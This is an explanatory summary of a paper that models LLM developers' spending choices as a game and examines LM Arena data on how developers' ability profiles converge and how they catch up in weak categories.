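The game in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* has several developers and several abilities. Each developer divides its spending among kinds of work, and its production function describes how that spending turns into abilities. A developer's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, weighted by the importance of each ability, minus the cost of the work.

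Developers with identical production functions can reach a stable outcome in which they all build the same mix of abilities. If their production functions are only similar, their mixes will be similar too, provided that small differences between them don't cause large changes in spending.

Developers may specialise if each has a strong advantage in a different area. In one example, two abilities count equally. One developer gains four times as much from working on the first as on the second, and its rival has the reverse advantage. At the example's costs, the outcome where each works only on the ability that gains it more is stable.

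Developers that use different methods can still produce similar models. In another example, the second ability carries 65% of the weight for both developers, so each puts its money into the kind of work that mainly improves that ability for it. The two kinds of work differ, but the models end up with almost exactly the same proportions of the two abilities.

A study of LM Arena results found partial convergence between developers. It compared each developer's best model in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, after adjusting for overall strength and the difficulty of each category. In 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category, scores were either above expectation in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Cohere's models, for instance, were consistently better at creative writing than their overall strength would predict. These relative strengths and weaknesses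 grew at first and later shrank.

Developers also tended to improve most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Each additional 10 rating points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at its next release. Measurement noise did not fully explain the pattern, but the data can't show that the leaderboard caused it. Developers would also catch up in their weak areas if good training methods spread between companies, or if customers complained about those weaknesses.

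LM Arena is a less precise target than a fixed suite because users bring their own requests. When a suite's components and weights are published, every developer can see more exactly what to work on, so their scores may converge more strongly than on LM Arena. As scores get closer, a developer needs a smaller improvement to overtake a competitor, so each has more reason to prepare for the tests again.
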